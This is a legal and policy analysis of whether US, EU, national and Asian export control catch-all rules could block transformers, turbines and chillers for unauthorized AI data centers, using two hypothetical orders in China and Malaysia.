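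The stated reason suggests that BIS was relying on the inform clause in section 744.23. If so, it must have read "a certain end-user" loosely enough to cover every buyer in China, and it could read the phrase the same way in a letter about chillers.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that BIS's later move to case-by-case review for chips of this class coincided with higher US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds.

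The letters on chip-design software had nearly the same timetable as the ethane letters. BIS wrote to Cadence on May 23, the same day as its first letter to Enterprise. Synopsys received its letter on May 29, and Siemens, the third major supplier, also received one. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported that BIS withdrew the requirements for all three on July 2.

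No letter to a maker of transformers, power-station turbines or data center chillers appears to have become public. Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025), a Reuters story, describes the nearest case, the suspension of export licenses for parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear plants. The suspensions affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Those sales already needed licenses, so BIS could stop them without using an inform clause to create a new requirement.

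The same story mentions a new license requirement for a supplier of hydraulic fluids. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* reports that the letters of that period also affected sellers of certain chemicals and machinery. BIS was evidently willing to send these letters to sellers of ordinary industrial goods, and a power equipment maker could have received one.

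Publicly traded companies tend to announce letters that could hurt their business, which is how the ethane letters became known. A privately owned chiller company, or a small division of a large manufacturer, could receive one without investors or competitors hearing about it.

### Letters for Orders A and B

For Order A, BIS could cite the operation of a supercomputer in China and name the data center's owner as the end user. The letter could cover American chillers, pumps, switchgear and generators, whatever their classification. It would be weakest for equipment that also serves other customers, such as a utility's substation transformer.

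BIS could instead cite the risk of military use, as it did for ethane in 2025. An AI cluster is at least as plausible a source of military support as a plastics plant, so BIS would have little trouble meeting the standard it used then. It also would not have to explain how an electrical transformer helps operate a supercomputer.

Neither kind of letter would cover the Swedish turbine, which is outside the EAR. Section 744.6 has an inform clause for US persons that can cover foreign goods, so BIS could use it against an American company selling a French-built turbine. But the company's activity would have to be one that "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to the eCFR text. A commercial cluster's computing power would not be enough by itself.

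Order B is a much harder case because the supercomputer end use applies only to machines in Macau or Country Group D:5, and Malaysia is not in that group. BIS could rely on that end use only if it thought someone would divert the equipment to China, which is unlikely for 60 installed chillers.

Section 744.23 once contained BIS's main control on AI chips for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. In January 2025, BIS moved that requirement to section 742.6, which is outside part 744, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. The February 2025 version of section 744.23 still controlled less powerful chips for such companies. But that control depended on who would receive the chips, and a chiller company could reasonably argue that its machines are not "used in" a delivery of chips to somebody else.

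The best legal basis for Order B would be section 744.24, the November 2026 control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, if that section has an inform clause broad enough to cover equipment. If it doesn't, BIS would probably have to rely on section 744.21, which would require it to find an unacceptable risk that the equipment would support a Chinese military end use or end user. A commercial lease to a Chinese company would be weak evidence of that risk.

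Copying the wording of the ethane letters might not work either. Those letters applied when a purchaser, consignee, end user or other party was in China, or was a Chinese military end user. In Order B, an American factory sells chillers to a Malaysian developer whose tenant is a Chinese company. The tenant is a party only if BIS treats it as the end user of its landlord's chillers. BIS could avoid that argument by naming the Malaysian site and requiring a license for anything the American manufacturer sends there, if it could justify the finding of risk.

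### Fast, but one company at a time

A letter is the quickest way to stop a sale because BIS doesn't have to draft a regulation or persuade the committee that decides on Entity List entries. The last ethane cargo for China before the shutdown left Energy Transfer's Gulf Coast terminal on the same day BIS wrote to Enterprise.

BIS can also use a letter to require a license for one data center's turbines without affecting a hospital's generators, and to act on intelligence it wouldn't want to publish. The letter may not stay secret, however. Enterprise told its investors about the first ethane letter after six days, and anyone with ship-tracking data could see the tankers waiting.

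The main practical weakness of a letter is that it doesn't bind the recipient's competitors. Energy Transfer received its letter 11 days after Enterprise and could have kept supplying China until then, but it doesn't seem to have done so. A tanker that usually served China arrived at the company's Texas dock around May 26, stayed there into June and then left for India. Perhaps the company or its customer expected a second letter. A competitor with less to lose might have taken the business.

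For some equipment, BIS could cover all American manufacturers by writing to each one. A handful of companies make most of the large chillers built in the United States, and even fewer make power-station turbines. This would be harder for diesel generators and medium-voltage transformers, which have many more sellers, including distributors with units in stock. BIS can also use an inform clause to publish a notice in the Federal Register that applies to everyone, as it did for US persons who support advanced chip factories. But a public notice isn't secret and is much less precise than a letter.

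BIS couldn't use a letter to impose a license requirement on a Chinese transformer company. Two letters stopped the ethane trade because China had no other large supplier. The nuclear suspensions are a closer comparison for power equipment. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) cites an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences who thought the suspensions lacked "real teeth" because China had already replaced much of the imported technology. The analyst has an obvious interest in saying so, but the same argument is hard to dismiss for transformers because China has a large transformer industry.

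A company that thinks BIS's grounds are weak can't expect much help from a court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried the second argument against its Entity List entry, and in 2022 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the listing. Defenders of these limits on review can point out that courts are poorly placed to second-guess intelligence about a foreign military, but the limits also mean that few outsiders can check whether BIS has such intelligence.

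The ethane case gives reason for doubt. Somasekhar and Freifeld reported that the government imposed its restrictions after accusing China of slowing rare earth exports, and withdrew the ethane requirement a week after the two countries settled that dispute. Ethane's military uses had not changed between May and July. Bloomberg's *US Allows Ethane Cargoes to Sail to China But Not Discharge* (2025) described the curbs as leverage in trade negotiations.

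The letters may well have worked as a bargaining tactic. But a government that wanted to keep power equipment away from unauthorized clusters would need a restriction that lasted longer than the ethane letters did and stayed in place through the next trade deal. A cracker uses ethane every day and may have to shut within weeks without it, while a data center buys its transformers once and waits a year or more for the largest ones. If BIS sent a letter early in that wait and withdrew it 40 days later, the transformer could still arrive on time. A letter sent just before shipment would do more damage, especially if the buyer gave up on the American unit and had to order another one built to its specifications.

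## Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation and related EU and national powers

BIS can't use a letter to stop a Swedish factory from selling a turbine that isn't subject to the EAR. EU export law applies when the turbine leaves the EU, but it is much less clear that supplying an AI data center is grounds for requiring a license under that law.

The EU's general catch-all is Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation. It covers unlisted dual-use items, and national authorities such as BAFA in Germany apply it. A transformer can supply a barracks as well as a hospital, so an exporter would struggle to argue that it isn't a dual-use item.

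### Weapons, illegal exports and military production

Article 4 is broadest for weapons of mass destruction. A national authority can require a license to export an unlisted item to any destination if the item may be intended, even in part, for use "in connection with" developing, making, operating or storing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Work on missiles that could carry such weapons also counts. If a Chinese weapons laboratory planned to simulate warheads in Order A's data center, the authority could require a license for the site's transformers. It could do the same for Order B if the laboratory rented servers in Malaysia. But, as under the US weapons controls, the authority would need some reason to think that the cluster would do such work.

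Article 4 also covers parts for military goods that were illegally exported from an EU country. This resembles a rule against equipping unauthorized clusters, because in both cases an earlier violation is the reason for controlling an ordinary part. But Article 4 requires the illegally exported goods to be on a national military list, and Nvidia's commercial chips are not on those lists. A data center's transformer is also not a part of its chips.

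For other military purposes, Article 4 applies only if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo. The Regulation limits "military end-use" to three situations:

- A customer will build the item into something on a national military list.
- A customer will use "production, test or analytical equipment", or components for it, to develop, produce or maintain such military items.
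- A plant that makes such military items will use the item as an unfinished product.

Order B does not meet the embargo condition because its buyer and its site are both in Malaysia, which is not under an arms embargo. The tenant's nationality is irrelevant. The result might change if the Chinese tenant bought the chillers itself, because China could then be the purchasing country.

### A transformer for a military model

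Suppose, leaving the embargo aside for now, that Order A's data center will train a model for the Chinese armed forces. The site's electrical transformers will not become part of a weapon and are not unfinished products, so they could qualify only as production, test or analytical equipment for a military item.

The model might be a military item, because Category ML21 of the EU's Common Military List covers some software specially designed for military use, including command-and-control software. The category might cover a model trained specifically to direct military units, but almost certainly not a general-purpose model that the army later adopted.

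If the model qualifies, the servers that train it are arguably production equipment, and a cold plate bolted to one of their chips is a component of that equipment. A chiller for the whole hall is harder to describe this way, and a substation transformer is harder still, since it would supply the same electricity to any tenant.

Article 4's military end-use control probably doesn't cover the transformer, although no court appears to have decided the point. The EU's legislators used the broad phrase "in connection with" for weapons of mass destruction, but only a short list of equipment for other military purposes. They also left out anything like "supports or contributes to", the phrase that makes the US definition of a military end use broad enough to cover ethane. An authority could still argue that the control covers the transformer because nobody can train a model without power.

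### The 1989 declaration on China

The embargo condition is an even bigger obstacle for Order A. The Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, where national ministers meet, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The Council's 2014 embargo on Russia clearly meets this definition.

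The embargo on China is older and looser. On June 27, 1989, about three weeks after the Tiananmen Square killings, the leaders of the member states, meeting in Madrid as the European Council, issued a declaration that called for ending military cooperation with China and embargoing the arms trade with it. The EU Sanctions Map, an official website, describes this as a "political declaration" and links no legal act to it. The embargo rests on a single sentence, according to a note in *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989 (English Text)*, published by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

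The European Council is also a different body from the Council, and the EU treaties did not provide for common positions until 1993. So on a plain reading, China is not under an arms embargo for the purposes of Article 4, even though people commonly say the EU has one.

Member states may still disagree about this. GRIP, a Brussels research group on peace and security, reports in *China* that they have never agreed on the embargo's scope and that each interprets it for itself. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that a state can read the embargo broadly enough to include everything on its national munitions list.

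Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs implements the arms ban partly through a 2008 common position on military exports. The common position sets general criteria for arms exports and requires member states to respect existing embargoes. It doesn't impose a new embargo on China, which weakens the argument that the Council, by adopting it, gave the 1989 declaration the legal form it lacked.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), a summary of national measures, describes a Dutch general license for information-security products. The license excludes countries under an arms embargo as the Regulation defines it and also excludes China by name, which may mean that Dutch officials don't think the definition covers China. This evidence is weak because the same list names Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were long under an OSCE embargo, so the drafters may have named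 China only to be thorough.

The Council could settle whether China counts as an embargoed country under Article 4 by adopting a formal arms embargo, but all the member states would have to agree. Even then, the control would apply to a transformer only if its intended use met the narrow definition of military end use.

### Notice, awareness and suspicion

A national authority can trigger Article 4 by informing an exporter that its goods "are or may be intended" for one of the controlled purposes. The exporter then needs a license. This works much like a US inform letter. The Regulation doesn't specify how much evidence the authority must have.

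An exporter's awareness has a different effect under the Regulation from knowledge under the EAR. An exporter that is aware that its goods are intended for a controlled purpose must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a license. The Regulation doesn't define "aware", and it has no equivalent of the EAR's reference to a high probability.

Member states can also adopt a stricter test that requires a license when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that an item is for a controlled purpose. Sixteen have done so, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, although Belgium's rule covers only part of the country. The 11 that have not include Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland.

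The suspicion test applies in Sweden, where Siemens Energy builds smaller turbines, and in Italy, where Baker Hughes builds them. It does not apply in Germany or France, where Siemens Energy and GE Vernova build large turbines.

Which company signs the contract may also affect which country's rules apply. The exporter is normally the company that holds the contract with the foreign buyer and has the power to send the goods abroad. It applies for a license in its home country, even if the goods are made elsewhere. If Siemens Energy's German parent signed the contract for a Swedish-built turbine, BAFA would handle any application, and Sweden's suspicion test might not apply.

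The suspicion test lowers the evidence needed but doesn't add any new purposes. A Swedish supplier for Order B that met engineers from the Chinese tenant might well suspect that the data center would serve a Chinese company. Under Article 4, though, it would need a license only if it had grounds to suspect work on weapons of mass destruction.

The Regulation also controls technical assistance for listed items, including repairs under service contracts. Member states can extend this control to unlisted items. Sweden and Italy have done so, but Germany and France have not reported using this option. If the Swedish authorities warned a turbine company that a site supported nuclear weapons work, the company's technicians would need a license to repair the turbine there.

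### National controls for public security

Article 5 is a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, which must be "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. It doesn't cover power and cooling equipment, even for a data center that helps a government spy on its citizens, because that equipment would be the same as in any other data center.

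Article 9 is more promising because it allows a member state to prohibit or require a license for exports of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states and give precise reasons. By May 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had reported such rules, though some only give the government the power to act.

Several governments have used Article 9 to control exports related to advanced computing. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment and Finnish controls on high-performance chips such as GPUs. The German list covers cooling equipment only if it works at extremely low temperatures, like the systems used for some quantum computers. One entry starts at 0.1 degrees above absolute zero. Few customers need a cooler like that,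 so Germany could identify it by its specifications, but an ordinary data center chiller has no comparable distinguishing feature.

Lithuania has gone furthest with electrical equipment. In 2023 it banned exports of goods under listed customs codes through its road crossings with non-EU countries. The list includes transformers, switchgear and electric generators, but not gas turbines or chillers. Those roads lead to Russia and Belarus, so the aim is presumably to stop sanctions evasion. The ban doesn't affect a transformer shipped to Malaysia by sea, but it is a precedent for treating ordinary transformers as a public security matter.

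Finland can require a license for an unlisted item if the buyer might use it in a way that seriously threatens public security or Finland's own national security. This could cover a Finnish transformer for either order, even without an arms embargo or a connection to a listed military item. The government would need to explain why that particular data center posed such a threat.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted public security fairly broadly. In a 1995 case about Germany's refusal to let a company called Werner export a vacuum induction furnace to Libya, the court held that public security includes a country's external security, and that a serious disturbance to foreign relations could affect that security. A government could use this reasoning to block the export of a transformer for a cluster that would serve a hostile military.

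The argument would be weaker if the government's only objection was that the cluster's chips lacked a US license, because a breach of US law doesn't by itself endanger Sweden or Finland. The government might argue that the sale would damage its relations with the United States, but a court could see that as deference to another country's trade policy. The argument would be stronger if the cluster violated an international agreement that the exporting country had joined.

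Article 10 allows one member state to rely on another's national list. Suppose Sweden required licenses for large transformers and the Commission published the Swedish list. Even if Germany hadn't listed transformers itself, BAFA could then require a license for a large German transformer by informing its maker that the unit might be intended for a use of concern to public security.

The Article 10 route isn't available yet. Lester describes a July 2026 compilation of lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland but mentions no power equipment. Lithuania's list is a poor substitute because it bans exports at certain border crossings, while Article 10 depends on another member state having a license requirement.

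### Germany's power over a single transaction

Section 6 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows the government to restrict a particular transaction or order a company to take a particular action. The government can use this power only to avert a danger to interests such as Germany's essential security, its foreign relations or the peaceful coexistence of nations. Germany reports section 6 as one of its Article 9 measures. The power isn't limited to certain goods or countries, so it could cover a turbine, a service contract or both.

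However, the danger must exist in the individual case, so general concern about Chinese AI wouldn't be enough. For Order B, the government would need evidence about the tenant as well as the buyer. Unless the government puts the restriction into an ordinance within six months, the order lapses and the turbine could ship.

The power would cover a sale by Siemens Energy's German parent, but it is less certain that it would cover a sale by the Swedish subsidiary, which is a separate company in another country. The German government might order the parent not to help with the subsidiary's sale, but the subsidiary could perhaps complete it without help.

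Germany also has a catch-all based on a type of facility. Section 9 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance covers unlisted items for the construction or operation of a nuclear installation in any of nine countries, including Iran and Pakistan. It applies once BAFA has informed the exporter of such a use, and an exporter that already knows of the use must notify BAFA. A transformer that powers a reactor site's pumps is clearly for the site's operation, so nobody has to decide whether it is production equipment. Germany has no similar provision for AI data centers, though one would avoid much of the difficulty with Article 4.

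The table assumes that the equipment leaves from an EU country.

| Power | What the government needs | Order A (China) | Order B (Malaysia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, weapons of mass destruction | A possible intended use in connection with such weapons or their missiles | Only if the site supports such work | Only if the site supports such work |
| Article 4, military end use | An embargoed country and a use within the narrow definition | Probably not | No |
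| Article 4, illegally exported military goods | A part for those goods | No | No |
| Article 5 | An item specially designed for covert surveillance | No | No |
| Article 9 | A public security or human rights reason, and a national measure | Possible | Possible, but harder to justify |
| Article 10 | Another state's published license requirement, and a notice to the exporter | Not yet | Not yet |
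| Section 6, Germany | A danger in the individual case | Possible for a German exporter | Possible for a German exporter, with evidence about the tenant |

Of these, Article 9 is the best basis for a lasting rule on Siemens Energy turbines and European transformers, and section 6 is the best way for Germany to stop one sale quickly. Either would be much easier to defend if the cluster had a military user.

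### When another member state permits the sale

Suppose BAFA has evidence of nuclear weapons work at Order A's site and tells a German company that its transformers need a license. Germany must give the other member states and the Commission relevant information about the decision, unless it considers the matter too sensitive. The other states must give that information "due consideration" and pass it to their customs authorities, but they don't have to impose the same requirement.

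The buyer could then turn to an Austrian factory. If the Austrian authorities sent no notice and the manufacturer had no grounds for suspicion, it could export the transformers without a license.

If Austria did require a license, it would have to check whether another member state had refused an "essentially identical transaction". Germany would normally have 10 working days to say whether it considered the two sales identical, and if it didn't reply, they would be treated as not identical. Austria could still grant the license, but it would have to notify the other states and explain its decision.

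Two sales are essentially identical only if they involve the same end user or consignee and items with essentially the same technical characteristics. If Germany refused to license a transformer, Austria would therefore not have to consult Germany about turbines for the same site.

Germany could also ask Austria to refuse the license because the export might harm Germany's essential security interests. Austria would have to start consultations immediately, but these are not binding and must end within 10 working days.

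A member state has a veto only when the goods are on its territory and the exporter applies for an individual license elsewhere in the EU. For most destinations, including China and Malaysia, that state's objection is binding. If Siemens Energy's German parent applied to BAFA to export a turbine from the Swedish factory, Sweden could block the license. Sweden could not use this veto if nobody had required a license, because there would be no application to object to.

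A seller might also try to move the goods to a more permissive member state before exporting them. About half of the member states, including Germany and Sweden, have extended their controls to some transfers within the EU. They can require a license for a transfer when the seller or the authority knows that the goods will then leave the EU and a direct export would need a license. This requirement doesn't apply if a company in the second member state will substantially process the goods, so building a German generator into an Italian turbine package might be enough to avoid it.

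One argument for leaving these decisions to national governments is that they have different intelligence, some of which they can't share. Another is that an EU-wide veto would let any one of them stop another's exports. But transformer factories in several member states can make similar units, so a refusal by one country may only move the order to another. Article 4 has no equivalent to the Regulation's joint procedure for cyber-surveillance items, in which the Commission publishes a license requirement once all the member states agree on it.

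### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission can't add a new purpose to Article 4 on its own. It can update Annex I, but only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in export control bodies or by ratifying treaties. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that a September update added some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies. If a future AI treaty required controls on transformers, the Commission could perhaps add them to Annex I. But the listing would also affect hospitals and factories outside the EU unless general licenses exempted them.

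Article 4 can be changed only if the Commission proposes an amendment and the European Parliament and the Council agree to it. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the Regulation, meant to identify shortcomings and draw lessons for improving the system. According to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the Commission must report its main findings to the Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body.

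As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed any change to Article 4. The Commission proposed the last full revision of the Regulation in September 2016, and it became law in May 2021. At that pace, an amendment proposed in 2027 would become law around the end of 2031. A member state could act much sooner under Article 9, because it must notify the others but doesn't need their consent.

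## Catch-all rules in other countries that make or tranship the equipment

Even if every EU member state refused to supply an unauthorized cluster, its developer could still order turbines from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan and transformers from Hyosung in South Korea. Both countries have catch-all controls, as do Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and China. None of these laws explicitly treats AI computing as a reason to control ordinary equipment, though China's is open-ended enough to allow it.

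| Country | Main law | Purposes | Trigger for power and cooling equipment | Order A (China) | Order B (Malaysia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Exporter's own findings for the first; usually a government notice for the second | Only with a link to weapons | Only with a link to weapons |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Knowledge, suspicion or notice | Only with a link to weapons | Only with a link to weapons |
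| Switzerland | Goods Control Act | Weapons of mass destruction | Knowledge, suspicion or notice | Only with a link to such weapons | Only with a link to such weapons |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Order 2008 | Weapons of mass destruction; military, police and intelligence customers in embargoed countries | Notice; awareness or suspicion for some uses | Yes, if the government gives notice that the buyer works for such a customer | Possibly, if the tenant does |
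| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Weapons of mass destruction | Knowledge, suspicion or a directive | Only in transit, and only with a link to such weapons | No, because the equipment is an import |
| China | Export Control Law | National security and interests; weapons of mass destruction; terrorism | Knowledge, constructive knowledge or notice | No, if the equipment is Chinese-made | Legally possible but unlikely |

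### Japan's 2025 reform

Japan's export control list has 15 groups of sensitive goods and a sixteenth that covers nearly everything else. The catch-all controls apply to this last group. A company needs a license to export a turbine if it learns that the buyer will use the turbine for weapons of mass destruction, unless it is going to one of 27 partner countries.

Until October 9, 2025, the rule for conventional weapons required a license for a sale to China only if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sent the exporter a notice. Sellers of certain higher-risk goods must now apply for a license on their own initiative if they find that a customer will use the goods for conventional weapons, or if the customer's background raises that concern. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) attributes the change to the discovery, after Russia invaded Ukraine, that Japanese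 machine tools and electronic components were helping to produce conventional weapons.

METI identifies the higher-risk goods by customs code. Its summary mentions machine tools, integrated circuits, aircraft parts, and navigation and inspection equipment, but not turbines, transformers or chillers. A turbine maker should still check the codes, because the international tariff system puts aircraft engines and ground-based gas turbines under the same heading.

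Goods without a code on that list fall into a residual category. METI (2025) requires exporters of these goods to check for conventional military uses only when they sell to countries under UN arms embargoes, which don't include China or Malaysia. If Mitsubishi's turbines are in the residual category, the conventional-weapons control would apply to either order only if METI sent a notice.

METI can send a notice when it judges that a customer may use the goods to develop, make or use conventional weapons (METI, 2025). It then grants a license only if it no longer has that concern. Because the rule covers using weapons, METI has more scope to act than a European authority has under Article 4's narrow definition of military end use. If a model in the data center chose targets for military drones, METI could argue that the turbine was helping an army use its weapons, though the link would still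 be remote. It could make the same argument for Order B, since the notice doesn't depend on an arms embargo.

METI also publishes a list of foreign organizations that it considers a possible weapons risk, with 835 entries in 15 countries and regions (METI, 2025). If Order A's buyer were listed over concerns about weapons of mass destruction, Mitsubishi would have to apply for a license unless it was clear that the turbine would not be used for them.

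METI's overview of the reform, *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), acknowledges that companies are finding it harder to check how customers will use dual-use goods. The reform nevertheless relies more heavily on companies' judgment.

### South Korea's situational license

South Korea calls its catch-all license a "situational license" because suspicious circumstances can make a license necessary. The Foreign Trade Act lists several, such as when a buyer won't disclose the final use, refuses installation or maintenance, or orders equipment beyond its technical abilities. A transformer maker could easily notice any of these, since it often installs large units itself.

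But the circumstances have to suggest a weapons purpose. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) defines the controlled goods by their possible use in weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. A 2020 amendment explicitly added conventional weapons, after Japan criticized a gap in South Korea's law. If the developer in Order B refused to name its tenant, a Korean transformer maker would have reason to ask more questions but wouldn't need a license if nothing pointed to weapons.

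South Korea has also used situational licenses much like a control list. In 2022, exporters needed them for 57 specified items bound for Russia. By September 2026 the number was 1,402, according to Yoon & Yang. With a list like that for China, a transformer maker could look up its product without investigating the customer.

The government may have the power to write such a list. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) describes a July 2024 amendment that gave South Korea a legal basis for export controls outside the international regimes. Using that power against China, South Korea's largest trading partner, would be a much bigger political decision than using it against Russia.

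### Swiss headquarters and foreign factories

Switzerland's catch-all, under the Goods Control Act and its ordinance, covers unlisted goods that may be intended for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or their delivery systems. Switzerland doesn't appear to have a general catch-all for conventional military uses. A Swiss transformer for a data center that served the Chinese army would probably need a license only if the army's work there involved weapons of mass destruction.

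Hitachi Energy, one of the largest transformer makers, is headquartered in Zurich but builds most of its large power transformers outside Switzerland. EU law governs exports from its factory in Ludvika, Sweden, and a transformer from one of its Chinese factories would cross no border to reach Order A. A stricter Swiss catch-all would therefore have little effect unless it also covered sales that a Swiss headquarters arranges between other countries.

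### The UK's military end-use control

The UK kept the EU's narrow military end-use control after Brexit and then added a broader one. *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022) lets the government require a license for unlisted dual-use goods by telling an exporter that a "relevant entity" may use them. A relevant entity can be the armed forces, police, security services or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or anyone who develops, produces or uses dual-use items on their behalf.

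The same order added China to the embargoed destinations for these controls, which settled for the UK the question that remains open in the EU. A government notice, *NTE 2022/17* (2022), explains that this did not expand the UK's partial arms embargo on China.

Siemens Energy builds smaller gas turbines in Lincoln, England. If Order A's buyer trained models for the Chinese army, the UK government could require a license for a Lincoln turbine without showing that the turbine was part of a weapon or helped to make one. It would have to conclude that the sale could have a serious consequence, such as a threat to British national security, a breach of human rights or internal repression. The control could therefore cover a turbine for a data center that helped the Chinese police suppress dissent, which the EU's catch-all for surveillance equipment would not.

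Equipment wouldn't necessarily be exempt because civilian customers share the site. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Military end-use controls* (2026) gives the example of a university laboratory that wants analytical equipment for civilian research. The government may require a license if other teams could use the equipment for military work. A turbine that powers every server in a building presents a similar problem if some of those servers do military work.

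The broader control could also cover Order B, because it has no condition about the destination. In another example, a company sells underwater survey equipment to a distributor in a country that isn't under an embargo, and the distributor could install it on a ship that an embargoed country's navy operates. But that navy would operate the ship carrying the equipment, while in Order B the Malaysian operator would own the turbine and the Chinese tenant would use only the servers. The government could reply that the control covers goods intended "in part" for a relevant entity.

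This control applies only once the government sends a notice. An exporter's own awareness triggers only the narrower controls, although the government encourages companies to ask for advice. Notices often follow a license application or a customs inspection, so a turbine could already be at the port when its maker learns that it needs a license.

The control would still not cover a purely commercial cluster, even if all its chips lacked American licenses. The Export Control Joint Unit's list of goods that have commonly needed licenses includes chipmaking equipment and cryogenic equipment for quantum computers, but not transformers or ordinary chillers.

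### Malaysia's AI chip directive

Malaysia has gone furthest of these countries in applying an old catch-all to AI hardware. Under section 12 of its Strategic Trade Act, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will serve a "restricted activity" must give at least 30 days' notice before exporting it, transhipping it or bringing it into the country in transit. The act defines a restricted activity as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or doing business with people who do.

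On July 14, 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) applied the section to AI chips. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all such shipments needed a permit, effective immediately. The measure was meant to close regulatory gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to its control list.

The legal text differs from the announcement. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) identifies chips by performance, whatever their origin. Its main threshold is 4,800 TPP, the same as in the American chip entry and less than a third of an H100's score. But the directive repeats section 12's condition about weapons. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading an exporter with no reason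 to suspect a weapons-related use doesn't have to give notice.

MITI seems to expect notice anyway. Its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit an assessment form for every chip that meets the specifications or whose status they can't determine. The form asks for the end user, the intended use and any re-export authorization from the country of origin. If MITI decides the shipment needs a permit, the exporter must supply the foreign re-export license with its application.

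Malaysia is using a law against weapons of mass destruction to check whether commercial chips have American permission to move. This is strong evidence that a government can quickly extend an old catch-all to AI hardware without asking its legislature to add a new purpose. The evidence that the extension is legally sound is weaker, because no court appears to have ruled on it and a company prosecuted over an ordinary commercial shipment could argue that section 12 didn't apply. A company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit for a knowing violation and up to 10 million for an unknowing one.

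The chip directive is a weak precedent for transformers because it works largely like a control list, in that an exporter can tell from a data sheet whether a chip meets the thresholds. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), issued a month later, is a closer precedent. It covers isocyanates, industrial chemicals used mostly in polyurethane foam, and the equipment that makes them. MITI declared that these goods may serve a restricted activity, and every exporter then needed a permit, whatever it knew about the buyer. But some isocyanates are also ingredients in solid rocket fuel, and MITI would find it harder to show that transformers contribute to missiles.

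Neither directive would stop Order B, because both apply to goods leaving or passing through Malaysia, and the data center's equipment would stay there. Section 12 could affect Order A if a ship carrying its transformers stopped at a Malaysian port, but only if someone suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction.

Malaysia has other ways to influence a data center on its territory. After the United States added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its trade blacklist in November 2026, Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them. A similar order could keep a tenant out of Order B's building even after all the chillers were installed, which supplier countries can't do once they have shipped the equipment.

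But Malaysian officials may not know who the tenant is. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips or make data centers disclose their end users. Industry participants estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. In November, 16 months after introducing the permits, MITI was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. Some chips may have left before the permits were introduced, but the permits evidently didn't give the ministry a complete record.

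The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list to enforce export* (2026) quotes Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asking Washington to "give us a list" of the companies importing Nvidia chips. A Japanese turbine maker would presumably know even less about those companies than he does. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would not accept American conditions barring Chinese companies from investing there, so better information wouldn't guarantee Malaysia's cooperation over Order B.

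### China could use the same tool

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers the broadest range of risks of these laws. Article 12 requires a license for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that they may endanger China's "national security and interests", contribute to weapons of mass destruction or be used for terrorism. The 2024 regulations on dual-use exports repeat this test. The law also allows temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years.

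These powers wouldn't normally obstruct either order. Chinese transformers for Order A stay in China. The Ministry of Commerce could require an export license for the transformers for Order B, but it has little reason to obstruct a data center that will serve a Chinese company.

If China joined an international agreement on large AI clusters, it might need fewer legal changes than the other countries to enforce the agreement through export controls on equipment. This is because the ministry could notify transformer makers that supplying a prohibited cluster would endanger national interests, without having to link the transformers to a weapon.

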